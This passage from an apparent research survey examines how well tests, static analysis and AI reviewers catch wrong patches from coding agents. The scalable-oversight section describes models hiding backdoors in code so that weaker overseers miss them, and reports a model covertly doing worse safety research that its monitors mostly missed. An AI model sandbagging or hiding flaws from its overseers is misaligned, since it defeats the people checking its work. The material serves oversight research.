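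In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of 20 requests, the behaviour most at risk was what the agent had added for earlier requests. Breaking existing behaviour was the most common reason for a chain's first failure for every model, at 37–55%. Cuadron and Gupta traced 1,251 failures of this kind to a protected test. In 1,111 of them, the broken test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, and in only 126 the agent broke just the original project's tests. The agents could no longer see the conversations in which they had written the broken features, and had never seen the tests. In one case, an agent concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned code it had written for request 8, which made two of that request's tests fail. The agent's wrong assumption caused a regression, but someone who classified the error from the failed test alone would record only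 the regression.

Newer models seem to break existing tests less often, though not every new version improves on the last. In *TensorBench* (2026), which sets tasks in a software framework for numerical computing, 27.1% of the patches by Claude 4.6 broke at least one existing test, compared with 16.1% for Claude 4.7. Across successive versions of Codex, the rate rose from 28.1% to 36.7% and then fell to 23.6%, although each version solved more tasks than the one before.

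Some changes in behaviour surface only when someone builds on the code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, deleted the contents of functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed every existing test expected to pass, then gave an agent a further task, once with the rewritten functions and once with the developers' originals. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved a smaller share of tasks when building on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 points.

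To explain the gap, Patel and colleagues examined the cases where only one of the two versions led to success. Changes to input checks and error handling, such as returning an empty value where the original raised an error, helped explain which version it was, but standard measures of the rewritten code's complexity and length did not. When the rewritten code contained such a change, the odds that the human version was the successful one were 1.83 times as high. But an AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to these changes, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

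Pan and colleagues found no comparable disadvantage from building on agent-written code. Agents completed the next task without breaking anything in 56.6% of cases when they started from code that agents had built up and that passed all the earlier tests, compared with 54.3% when they started from the developers' code. Pan and colleagues used newer models and different tasks than Patel and colleagues, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

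### What static analysis can reach

Static analysis needs no test input, so it might be expected to catch some of what tests miss. Whether it does depends on whether the mistake breaks a rule that someone can state without knowing the purpose of the code. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, gives an example from software that controls what an AI agent may do. A user allows an action for the current session, and the program records the permission as permanent. In simplified form:

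```python
def grant(choice):
    if choice == "allow_session":
        return Permission(kind="allow_always")
```

A type checker verifies that each value has a type the surrounding code accepts. Here `choice` is a string, and comparing it with another string is allowed. `Permission` accepts a `kind`, `"allow_always"` is one of the permitted kinds, and the function returns a permission. Each step passes, but the checker never compares what the user chose with what the program granted. A tool that searches for suspicious patterns also misses the error, because a correct line that granted a permanent permission would look exactly the same. The type checker also accepts the "Save as new" condition, because combining two booleans gives another valid boolean.

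A team can sometimes express its intention in the code so that a tool can check it, but someone has to think of the relevant distinction first. For example, if session permissions and permanent permissions were separate types, and this branch had to return a session permission, the type checker would reject the line.

Swallowed errors are a different matter. Another of Kwon's examples, again simplified here, comes from code that requests approval before an agent runs a dangerous command:

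```python
try:
    return request_approval(command)
except Exception:
    return "deny"
```

If the request itself fails, the program reports a refusal, and the caller has no way to distinguish it from a real one. Both paths return text, so the type checker accepts the code. Pylint has a pattern rule against catching every `Exception` in this way, and its warning points to the right line. The developer must still decide whether denying the command was a deliberate precaution. In Wagner and colleagues' comparison, static analysers also clearly outperformed tests at finding poor error handling.

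Kwon nevertheless counts silent failures among four classes of defect that static analysis is structurally unable to catch. The other three are violations of the intended meaning, such as the permanent permission, conditions that the documentation states but the code doesn't enforce, and checks that can never take effect. Only the first of the four seems to belong there fully. A team can encode many documented conditions as types, and an analyser that tracks a value's possible range can find some unreachable checks.

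The evidence for the classes is also weak. An AI reviewer found the defects in five files, and Kwon derived the classes from those same files. Kwon did not run any static analyser on the files, but inferred from the projects' use of automated checks that the tools had missed the defects. Kwon reports that all 49 defects fit the four classes, but the counts for the classes add up to 41.

The hand-classified patches give a rough idea of how much static analysis could add. Of Yu and colleagues' 100 wrong patches, a type checker would be most likely to catch the seven with type mismatches, provided the code declares its types. Of Wang and colleagues' 22, two had plain coding errors. One of these tried to catch an exception using a name it had never defined. Python looks up such a name only when an exception occurs, so the tests passed, but a static analysis rule against undefined names would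 have found the error.

That suggests that analysers would catch somewhere around a tenth of the wrong patches that pass tests, and that these would differ from the ones a second round of testing would catch. This is a guess based on labels. Measuring the catch rate would require running the analysers on patches already known to be wrong and checking whether each warning described the error, as Habib and Pradel did for human-written Java. Counts of warnings on AI-written code, like those of Cotroneo and colleagues, can't provide that rate because they don't start from known defects.

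### When the tests are wrong

Tests also reject correct work. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI examined SWE-Bench Pro after the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken. A separate review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

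Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, some task descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and other descriptions were misleading. All of these problems can make a correct solution fail. The remaining problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature, which can let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI review for 4.1%. Yu and colleagues exposed at least one wrong patch in a much larger share of tasks, 97 of the 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks they strengthened. However, a test suite can let one wrong patch through without OpenAI's reviewers calling the whole task broken.

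If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must pass broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of it. A high score may therefore include solutions that only weak tests would accept.

OpenAI had earlier found that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal, partly because of its design and partly because models had probably seen its tasks in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but has now withdrawn that recommendation. Prior exposure matters for the error rates above as well as for the scores. On an older public benchmark of vulnerabilities, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches were nearly the same as the developers' own. If agents remember some correct fixes, the share of wrong patches among those that pass will probably be higher on new work than on these benchmarks.

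Faulty tests also distort the classification of errors. When a test checks for a detail that the request left out, a patch that fails it looks like misread intent. An AI judge suspected that the benchmark was at fault in a third of the 4,787 failed requests that Cuadron and Gupta labelled, though it usually only read the evidence and didn't rerun anything.

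## Experiments with AI reviewers judging a single change

Review can catch a wrong change that has passed the tests, and many teams now use a second AI system as the reviewer. To measure how well such a reviewer works, researchers have it judge changes they already know to be right or wrong. The reviewer doesn't see the correct labels, and the researchers compare its verdicts with those labels.

### Scoring a judge against known answers

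The design comes from research on scalable oversight. When a system knows more than the people judging it, they can't easily tell whether their way of judging it works. To solve this problem, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed a year earlier, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants must get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and researchers use experts or an answer key to score the answers only at the end.

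The researchers' first experiment used multiple-choice questions and no code. On specialised exam questions, people working alone were right 57% of the time and the model at best 66%, but people who could question the model in a chat reached 75%. Only four people took part in each of the two tasks, after the researchers excluded one from each group for outperforming the model. The participants sometimes trusted the model too much. When their combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

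For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done. CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. It also made more trivial complaints and reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

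CriticGPT and the model it criticised were close relatives. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled what happens when the overseer is weaker. They had models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it, and rated both sides with the Elo system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, then

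$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The attacker's and overseer's ratings both tend to rise with a model's general ability, but at different rates in different games. In the code game, the attacker hides a backdoor in a program that must still pass its tests, and the overseer tries to find it. Extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer in this game. When the attacker is 400 points ahead in general ability, the fitted model predicts that oversight succeeds 10.0% of the time. This prediction includes the use of a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, wherever a chain would help.

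Stronger models won more often as attackers because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that better programmers make subtler errors, and Engels and colleagues had also instructed the attackers to deceive. The experiments that follow concern honest mistakes, and their results may not carry over to a model that hides poor work. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research and that its monitors mostly missed it.

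### A weaker reviewer and a plausible patch

Guo and colleagues tested weaker reviewers on real work by a coding agent. They had the agent, GPT-5.4, attempt tasks from two SWE-bench collections and labelled each result with the official tests, which the agent never saw. Each run's trace recorded the agent's steps, command output, patch and usually a closing summary. Of the 154 traces, 101 were defective. In 76 of these the patch omitted something, in nine it broke something that had worked, and in the other 16 the agent changed no code.

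Two thirds is a high share of failures for a model of that strength. The agent had only 12 turns per task, which probably explains some of the failures. The scheme had only those three labels for a defective result, so "omission" probably includes some patches with wrong code, like the Django `isnull` guard.

Six older or smaller models acted as reviewers, the smallest being Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each read evidence about a trace, without tools, and voted five times to accept, reject or call the case uncertain, and the majority decided. Guo and colleagues used 32 traces, all from Django, to settle the design and kept the other 122 for the final test.

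When shown only the patch, Llama accepted all nine omissions in the design set, while GPT-4.1 had a catch rate of 27%. Both raised few false alarms because they accepted nearly everything. Showing the full trace helped little. Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion parameters caught 17% of omissions from it, and none of the six reviewers achieved their best balance between catching omissions and over-rejecting changes with the full trace. Although a trace is long, it may contain nothing about a case the agent never considered.

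The reviewers might have been unable to judge an omission, or they might only have lacked the information to do so. To find out which, Guo and colleagues deleted one necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. Llama caught 7% of these omissions and GPT-4.1 caught 53%. When the evidence named the missing piece, both caught all 15. Even a small model can recognise an omission once someone has pointed it out, but in practice the reviewer needs that help.

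Guo and colleagues tried to automate that. A program set the changed code beside the requirements and added notes on what might be missing or risky, without checking whether the notes were true. On the design set, GPT-4.1 now caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. For the `isnull` patch, the notes included a warning that such a comparison can give surprising results for 0 and 1. Llama correctly rejected that patch, but with notes of this kind it also rejected about three quarters of all acceptable patches.

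Guo and colleagues conclude that the evidence has to be grounded, meaning that someone has run an independent check and the reviewer sees the result. They call a disputed point groundable if such a check can settle it. For example, anyone can run the code to find out whether Django still accepts `isnull=1`, so that point is groundable. A dispute over whether "take 20 off" meant 20 per cent is groundable only if the reviewer can consult the shop or its records.

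### Reviewers who know the official test results

To find out how much grounded evidence could help at best, Guo and colleagues gave the reviewers the official test results. For each reviewer, they used the design set to choose between two ways of presenting these results. They then ran the reviewers on the remaining 122 traces, 90 of which were defective.

| Reviewer | Catch, unchecked notes | Over-rejection, unchecked notes | Catch, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
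|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With unchecked notes, each of the six reviewers rejected defective and acceptable patches at almost the same rate. The largest difference was ten percentage points, which could be chance with only 32 acceptable patches. Their verdicts therefore gave little or no information about whether the code was right. The reviewers differed mainly in how often they rejected patches of either kind.

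When given the official test results, five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 judged all 122 traces correctly. But the official tests also define the correct labels, so the reviewers had been given the answers. Guo and colleagues therefore present this performance as an upper bound that no deployed reviewer can reach, since real projects have no official tests for a new change.

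The reviewers' remaining errors are odd for such an easy task. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen rejected almost half of the acceptable patches. In a later rerun, Guo and colleagues examined 198 of its mistaken rejections and found that 173 contradicted the evidence they cited, for instance by stating that the tests had failed while quoting the line that showed they had passed. Llama made the same mistake in all five votes on a correct PHP patch, apparently because the bug report described the original failure at length. When a test result is clear, a few lines of ordinary code can act on it more reliably than a small model.

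Larger models were not consistently better reviewers. With the official results, Llama did better than a model nine times as large. Without them, Qwen3, the largest reviewer of known size, caught the fewest defects. The models differ in many other ways, so a larger model from the same family might still do better. Increasing the number of votes from five to eleven also made little difference, changing the share of correct decisions by one to three percentage points on average.

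The unchecked notes also made reviewers less accurate on another set of patches. Guo and colleagues collected 61 correct patches by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, many of them in languages other than Python. Three reviewers accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of these patches when they had the notes, and 49, 61 and 61 when they had the official results.

### A review cascade without the official tests

Guo and colleagues then built a reviewer that a project could actually use. It is a cascade, which tries cheap checks first and stops as soon as one of them gives a decision:

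1. If the agent changed no code, the cascade rejects the submission.
2. If static analysis finds an error that the patch caused, such as a name that it left undefined, the cascade rejects. The restriction to errors caused by the patch is necessary, because without it the analyser rejected two correct patches during development.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the problem report and the patch and writes a test, in up to three attempts. The test must first fail on the unpatched code, and for the right reason, namely that the requested behaviour is missing. Otherwise the cascade discards it. The cascade then runs the test on the patched code, accepts the patch if it passes and rejects it if it fails.
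4. Llama reviews whatever is left, with five votes, and may abstain.

On 121 of the held-out traces (one file had gone missing), the catch rate was 0.76 and over-rejection was 0.66. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 68 | 15 | 6 | 89 |
| Acceptable | 21 | 4 | 7 | 32 |

The cascade accepted 19 submissions, 15 of which were defective. It decided 108 of the 121 submissions and got 33% of those wrong. Rejecting all 121 would have been wrong about 26% of the time. Guo and colleagues report that no usable alternative they tried decided as many cases without making more errors, but those alternatives did not include rejecting everything. Results were similar on 59 traces from a Gemini agent, with a catch rate of 0.80 and an over-rejection rate of 0.67.

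Most of the problems arose in the last stage. The automatic checks in the first three stages decided only 36 submissions, about 15 of which were empty, so they settled perhaps a fifth of the actual patches. The other 85 submissions went to Llama, which again had to judge without grounded evidence. It abstained on 13 and made 19 of the 21 mistaken rejections.

Fewer cases would have gone to Llama if more tests had been usable, but usable tests were hard to get. Guo and colleagues reran 18 failed tests in more faithful copies of the projects' environments, and none yielded a decision because the tests were faulty. Automatic test repair raised the number of decisions on the design set from 13 to 16 out of 32. Guo and colleagues also worried that a test generator that sees the patch might copy its mistakes, as happened when Konstantinou and colleagues had models write code and tests in one conversation.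 But Guo and colleagues found no test that passed the agent's patch and failed the developers' fix, and tests written without the patch were worse. The results may differ because Guo and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write the patches and another company's model to write the tests.

In a small test of a more active reviewer, GPT-4.1 reviewed 40 of the held-out traces with tools to search and run the code. It decided 55% of them, and 36% of its decisions were wrong, compared with 46% of the cascade's on the same traces. It read 58 to 84 times as much text but ran less than one command per trace on average, so the test is weak evidence of what a reviewer that made more use of its tools could do.

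### Why a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one

Patches were defective 82% of the time when a generated test still failed on the patched code, but acceptable only 30% of the time when the test passed. Guo and colleagues infer that a failure can justify rejecting a patch, but one pass should not justify accepting it.

The logic behind this is sound, especially for omissions. A pass covers only the behaviour that the test tried, and a patch with an omission usually does most of what the requester asked. Suppose a request calls for ten behaviours, a defective patch lacks one of them, and the test tries one of the ten at random. The probability $t$ that the test exposes the defect is then 0.1. If a share $q$ of all patches is defective and the test never fails a good one,

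$$P(\text{defective} \mid \text{fail}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{1-q}{(1-q) + q(1-t)}$$

With $q = 0.74$, as in the held-out set, a pass raises the probability that the patch is acceptable from 26% to 28%. Real tests may do even worse than random ones, because the test writer is likely to pick the behaviour that the request mentions most prominently, which the agent has probably handled.

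In one Django task that followed this pattern, the generated test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's patch, but it covered only part of the required behaviour, and the patch failed the official tests. In another task, the test required more than the request did, so both the developers' fix and the agent's failed it. Tests like that are why the first figure is 82% and not 100%.

However, the two percentages are poor evidence for the asymmetry. They appear to come from 11 failed tests, nine of them on defective patches, and ten passed tests, three of them on acceptable patches. That makes 16 of the 21 patches defective, or 76%. A failure raised the probability of a defect from 76% to 82%, and a pass raised the probability of an acceptable patch from 24% to 30%. Both increases are small, and the large gap between 82% and 30% mostly reflects how many of the patches were defective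 to begin with.

In a project where only 20% of changes were defective, tests with the same error rates would instead be more reliable when they passed than when they failed. A failure would correctly indicate a defect about 26% of the time, and a pass would correctly indicate a sound change about 85% of the time. The better reason to give failures more weight is that a developer can check them by reading the failed test and deciding whether the behaviour it requires is reasonable. A passed test doesn't show which other behaviour to examine.

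### Stronger reviewers that can run code

The reviewers in that study were deliberately weak, whereas *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used three current Claude models that could read the whole repository, run commands and write their own tests. The models reviewed 90 agent-written patches for Django, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The labels came from Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests. After a recheck corrected 11 of them, 55 patches were labelled wrong and 35 correct. Each model reviewed every patch at three settings of "effort", which controls how much work it does before answering. The table counts a few unusable verdicts as rejections.

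| Reviewer | Catch: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 53% | 55% | 2, 2, 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 40% | 51% | 2, 3, 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 36% | 49% | 2, 7, 4 |

Unlike Guo and colleagues' reviewers, these reviewers could tell correct patches from wrong ones. At high effort, Opus rejected 55% of the wrong patches and 6% of the correct ones. The models were stronger, had tools, and had instructions to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Any of these differences could explain why they rejected so few correct patches, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

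Even so, every setting let through at least 45% of the wrong patches. If 16.7% of patches are wrong before review, 9.1% of those that Opus accepts at medium effort would still be wrong. Repeating the review would probably add little, since Opus gave the same verdict on all 20 patches it reviewed twice. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose agent software relies on AI review, but they conclude that no setting reliably blocks wrong patches.

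Some of the apparent misses may have been correct decisions, because a reviewer who has only the problem report has no good reason to reject a patch for lacking behaviour that the report did not require. After the reviews, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three models under test, compare each wrong patch with the original report. It judged that the report required the tested behaviour in six cases, did not require it in 32, and was unclear in 14. The other three patches had no failing test to compare. The reviewers accepted wrong patches least often where the report did require the behaviour. Without the 32 patches where it did not, the sample is too small to show that more effort helps.

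The models' memory of Django also complicates the result. Given only the problem reports, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines that the developers' fixes added or changed, not counting lines that appeared in the reports. Reviews that visibly relied on such memories accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for other reviews. A patch that resembles the remembered fix may look right at a glance, or the patches in those reviews may have been harder to judge.

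### Catch rates by class of defect

None of these experiments gives separate catch rates for many kinds of defect. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tried to provide them in *CR-Bench*. They took bugs from SWE-bench, traced the lines that each fix replaced back to the pull request that introduced them, and had an AI reviewer examine that pull request without telling it about the bug. The main test set has 174 such bugs, and an AI model labelled each one by cause, consequence and severity.

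When the bugs are grouped by cause, the reviewers did best on structural defects, which are errors in the flow of logic, and on defects in the interfaces between components. They found none of the memory defects, which usually show up only when the program runs. When the bugs are grouped by consequence, the reviewers did best on slow code and on failures such as crashes, and worse on code that does not do what it should. Pereira and colleagues explain that an inefficient loop or a missing error handler has a recognisable form, while judging whether code does the right thing often takes knowledge from outside the diff. That fits the distinction between local faults and misread intent, but the numbers are small. About 80% of the bugs were structural, which leaves some 35 across all the other causes.

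In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), published in November, the researchers drew conclusions only about groups with at least 13 bugs. The best reviewers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with a step in which they criticised and revised their own reviews, found about a third of the known defects. Severity made a clear difference for both:

| Reviewer | High-severity defects found | Medium-severity defects found |
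|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.8% | 26.0% |

Two smaller models showed no clear difference. Self-criticism helped most with compatibility defects, raising GPT-5.2's catch rate from 12.8% to 43.6%. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1% of the known defects, though the AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that chose a reviewer by the usefulness of its comments could therefore pick one that misses most defects.

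The two versions differ on whether a more thorough review lowers the share of useful comments. In the first, self-criticism cut that share from 84% to 66% for GPT-5.2, while in the second it raised the share for every model. The first version used one AI judge and the second averaged three, which differed considerably in how many comments they accepted as useful, so comparisons within one version are more reliable than the absolute figures.

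Both versions probably contain too few of the defects that matter most here. Many omissions need a fix that only adds code. Such a fix replaces no lines, so it can't be traced back to an earlier pull request. The researchers also used an AI model to remove bugs it classified as impossible to infer from the code change. That is reasonable for a fair test of reviewers, but it removes many bugs caused by wrong assumptions about other parts of the system and most of those caused by misread intent.

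*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher catch rates on a larger benchmark of 1,000 changes, each with a bug that people had confirmed, from 98 open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. The rates are higher than in CR-Bench partly because the agents could explore the repository and run code, the models were newer and the bugs were different. The results can't show how often an agent would reject good work, because every change contained a known bug and an agent wasn't penalized for making four mistaken comments along with the right one.

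Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and Opus 5 found 79.6% of those. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people noticed only after the merge. The second figure is the better guide to what an AI reviewer adds, because human reviewers had missed those bugs.

Yang and colleagues also estimated that agents were less likely to find bugs that were less severe, required reasoning about code in several places, or did not affect what the program does. Large and varied changes made detection harder too. The researchers did not separate missing code from wrong code. Omissions may not be especially hard for a reviewer that has a full statement of the requirement. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models' explanations of a defect matched its true cause most often when logic was missing, at 81% of the time.

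When agents failed, some had believed a misleading change description or code comment, and others had overlooked how the rest of the repository behaved. They ran code in fewer than one in ten steps. A prompt encouraging more exploration improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%. Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on another 800 changes from one company's private repositories. Those changes could not have been in the models' training data, and many more of their bugs were impossible to recognise from the diff alone.

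## AI searches of whole repositories, and whether AI reviewers miss the same bugs

In the experiments so far, the reviewer had a specific change to examine. Teams also have agents search whole repositories for unreported bugs. These searches produce thousands of reports, enough to compare the bugs AI systems find with those people fix, and to test whether a second AI reviewer would find different bugs from the first.

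### Searching for bugs that maintainers later fixed

Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a large project, so *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) built a partial list from bugs that maintainers later fixed. It took 20 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as they stood on 1 January 2025, and used AI models to search the next 18 months of commits for bug fixes. This gave 2,457 bugs already present on that date. Coding agents then searched the January 2025 code for bugs without access to the internet or the later history. Another model counted an agent's report as a match if fixing the reported bug would also fix a listed one, or if fixing a listed bug would also fix the reported one.

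An agent told to search a whole project in one session reported very little. Claude Sonnet 5 made 86 reports across all 20 projects and caught 0.6% of the listed bugs. The researchers therefore divided the files into 740 groups and started a new session for each, which raised its catch rate to 7.9%. Here are some of the results with this method:

| Model and effort setting | Reports | Catch rate | Precision | Cost |
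|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 3,903 | 11.4% | 7.5% | $276 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |

No model that searched all 20 projects had a catch rate above 20.8% or a precision above 8.1%. A tenth model, Claude Opus 5, searched only five projects to limit the cost, and did about as well on them as Sol at medium effort. Models and settings that caught more bugs did so mainly by reporting more. The correlation between the number of reports and the number of bugs caught was 0.94, while precision barely changed.

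The list contains errors. When the researchers checked a sample of 100 listed bugs by hand, they rejected 12, for example because the code was not wrong. An AI model rejected 17 of the same 100, but it and the researchers agreed on only six rejections, so the researchers kept the whole set. These errors can't explain the low catch rates. If 12% of the entries are mistaken and Sol matched none of those, it would still have caught only about 24% of the genuine bugs.

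### Why most of the unmatched reports are real bugs

A precision of 8% sounds as if 92% of the reports were false. But a report counts as correct here only if the maintainers fixed that bug within 18 months, and they were still fixing bugs from the January 2025 code when the period ended. From the rate at which fixes tailed off, Paina and colleagues estimated that maintainers would fix between 5,195 and 9,389 of the original bugs within five to ten years. A perfect finder that reported exactly those bugs would have a measured precision of only

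$$\frac{2457}{9389} \approx 26\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{2457}{5195} \approx 47\%$$

The three curves the researchers fitted to the fixes give fairly similar bug totals for five years, but their totals for all time range from 13,030 to 747,859.

The researchers had a panel of AI judges check whether the reported bugs were real. The panel examined 100 reports from each of nine models and tried to demonstrate each bug on input that a real user might supply. It confirmed 85% of the reports on which it reached a verdict, and 84% of the subset that matched nothing on the list. The confirmation rate by model ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

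The 85% figure is probably somewhat too high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed on 93% of the reports that both could decide, but in all nine disagreements the panel had confirmed a bug that the researcher rejected. The researcher was unsure about 43 reports and confirmed 103 of the other 137, or 75%.

A real bug may also not be worth fixing. At their present pace, maintainers will have fixed only 21–27% of what the agents reported after ten years, leaving more than two thirds of the real bugs in place. Users may rarely encounter many of those bugs.

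### Which bugs agents report

An AI model sorted the listed bugs and the agents' reports into 33 types by cause. The table shows some of the largest differences, with the agents' shares averaged over 14 combinations of model and effort setting.

| Type of bug | Maintainers' fixes | Agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled degenerate value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
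| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Incorrect public type declaration | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Advertised feature not implemented | 4.7% | 2.6% |

The second and third rows are both missing cases, but a reviewer can find only one of them from the code alone. The `average` function fails on an empty list, and anyone who reads `sum(values) / len(values)` can ask what happens when the length is zero. Suppose another function reads dates written as 2025-01-31, but the documentation also promises support for "31 January 2025". Every line of that function may be correct, so a reviewer has to know about the second format to notice that its branch is missing. A single catch rate for all missing cases, like the made-up rates in the escape formula, would hide this difference.

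The table's percentages are shares of reports, not catch rates. An average run still reported 400 missing branches, compared with 439 on the maintainers' list, so agents do look for them. The maintainers' column also depends heavily on sqlglot, which translates database queries between dialects and supplied 512 of the 2,457 bugs. The agents caught only 3% of sqlglot's bugs on average. Each dialect sqlglot supports is another chance to leave out a branch or a table entry.

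### Bugs that show up only in use

Paina and colleagues also recorded what someone would need in order to see each bug cause a failure, much like the trigger in Orthogonal Defect Classification:

| Needed to see the failure | Maintainers' fixes | Agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| A particular input | 74.3% | 83.9% |
| A particular environment, such as a library version | 10.8% | 4.7% |
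| Interaction, or a person looking at the output | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Timing, simultaneous activity or heavy load | 6.8% | 4.6% |

The last three rows add up to 21.4% of the maintainers' fixes and 10.0% of the agents' reports. The agents mostly read code. Someone reading code can work out how a function handles zero, but may not be able to tell that two labels on a chart will overlap, or that a program fails with one version of a library. Users run into such problems and report them to the maintainers. Paina and colleagues suggest that agents might find more of these bugs if they operated the software as users do.

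That would close only part of the gap, because most of the listed bugs needed just a particular input. Even if all of Sol's matches were bugs of that kind, it would have caught only 28% of them.

The bugs that maintainers left unfixed differ too much in type from the ones they fixed for lack of time alone to explain it. Maintainers may not have known about a rare arithmetic error, or they may have known about it and given it low priority. Either explanation would produce such a difference, and the data can't separate the two.

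Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, come closer to showing why agents overlook bugs. They gave agents 100 repositories containing 4,068 known bugs and asked them to find and repair as many as possible. They kept only bugs that three AI models all judged recognisable from the repository alone. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, repaired 4.7%. On 20 of the repositories, the researchers then varied how much they told it:

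| Information given to GPT-5.6 Sol | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Files that the developers' fixes changed | 11.0% |
| Exact lines that the fixes changed | 19.2% |
| Exact lines, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% |
| Users' bug reports | 75.3% |
| Bug reports and exact lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% |

The two conditions with separate runs differ only in whether the agent received the bug report. Without it, the agent repaired fewer than half of the bugs, even though it was given the right lines and had no other task. With the report, it repaired 87.3%, so it evidently failed most often at recognising what was wrong. Guo and colleagues' small reviewers likewise recognised omissions once someone had named the missing piece. Some of the agent's failures may be undeserved, because it could have repaired a different real fault in the same lines and received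 no credit.

One bug in the collection, from the plotting library Matplotlib, involves the same mistake as the agent's guard for Django's `isnull`. The code tested whether a value was in `[True, False]`, so a user could not set a certain offset to 1.

### How far repeated runs and other models overlap

When GPT-5.6 Luna searched the PROBE projects again with the same instructions, on average 57% of one run's reports also appeared in another. To compare this with Luna's agreement with the maintainers, Paina and colleagues calculated a ratio for each type of bug. They divided the share of one run's reports that a second run also made by the share of the maintainers' bugs that the second run caught. A ratio of 1 would mean that Luna agreed with itself only as much as with the maintainers. Across 28 types, the median was 6.3 and the lowest was 2.9. Agents and maintainers therefore find different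 bugs even within the same type.

Even different models tended to catch and miss the same bugs. When all nine Luna runs in the comparison had caught a listed bug, other models caught it 87% of the time. When none had, other models caught it 5% of the time. Picking bugs at random within each type would have given 12–17% in both cases. As with Knight and Leveson's separately written programs, some cases are hard for nearly all of them. The experiment may exaggerate this overlap a little, since every model received the same instructions, groups of files and project descriptions.

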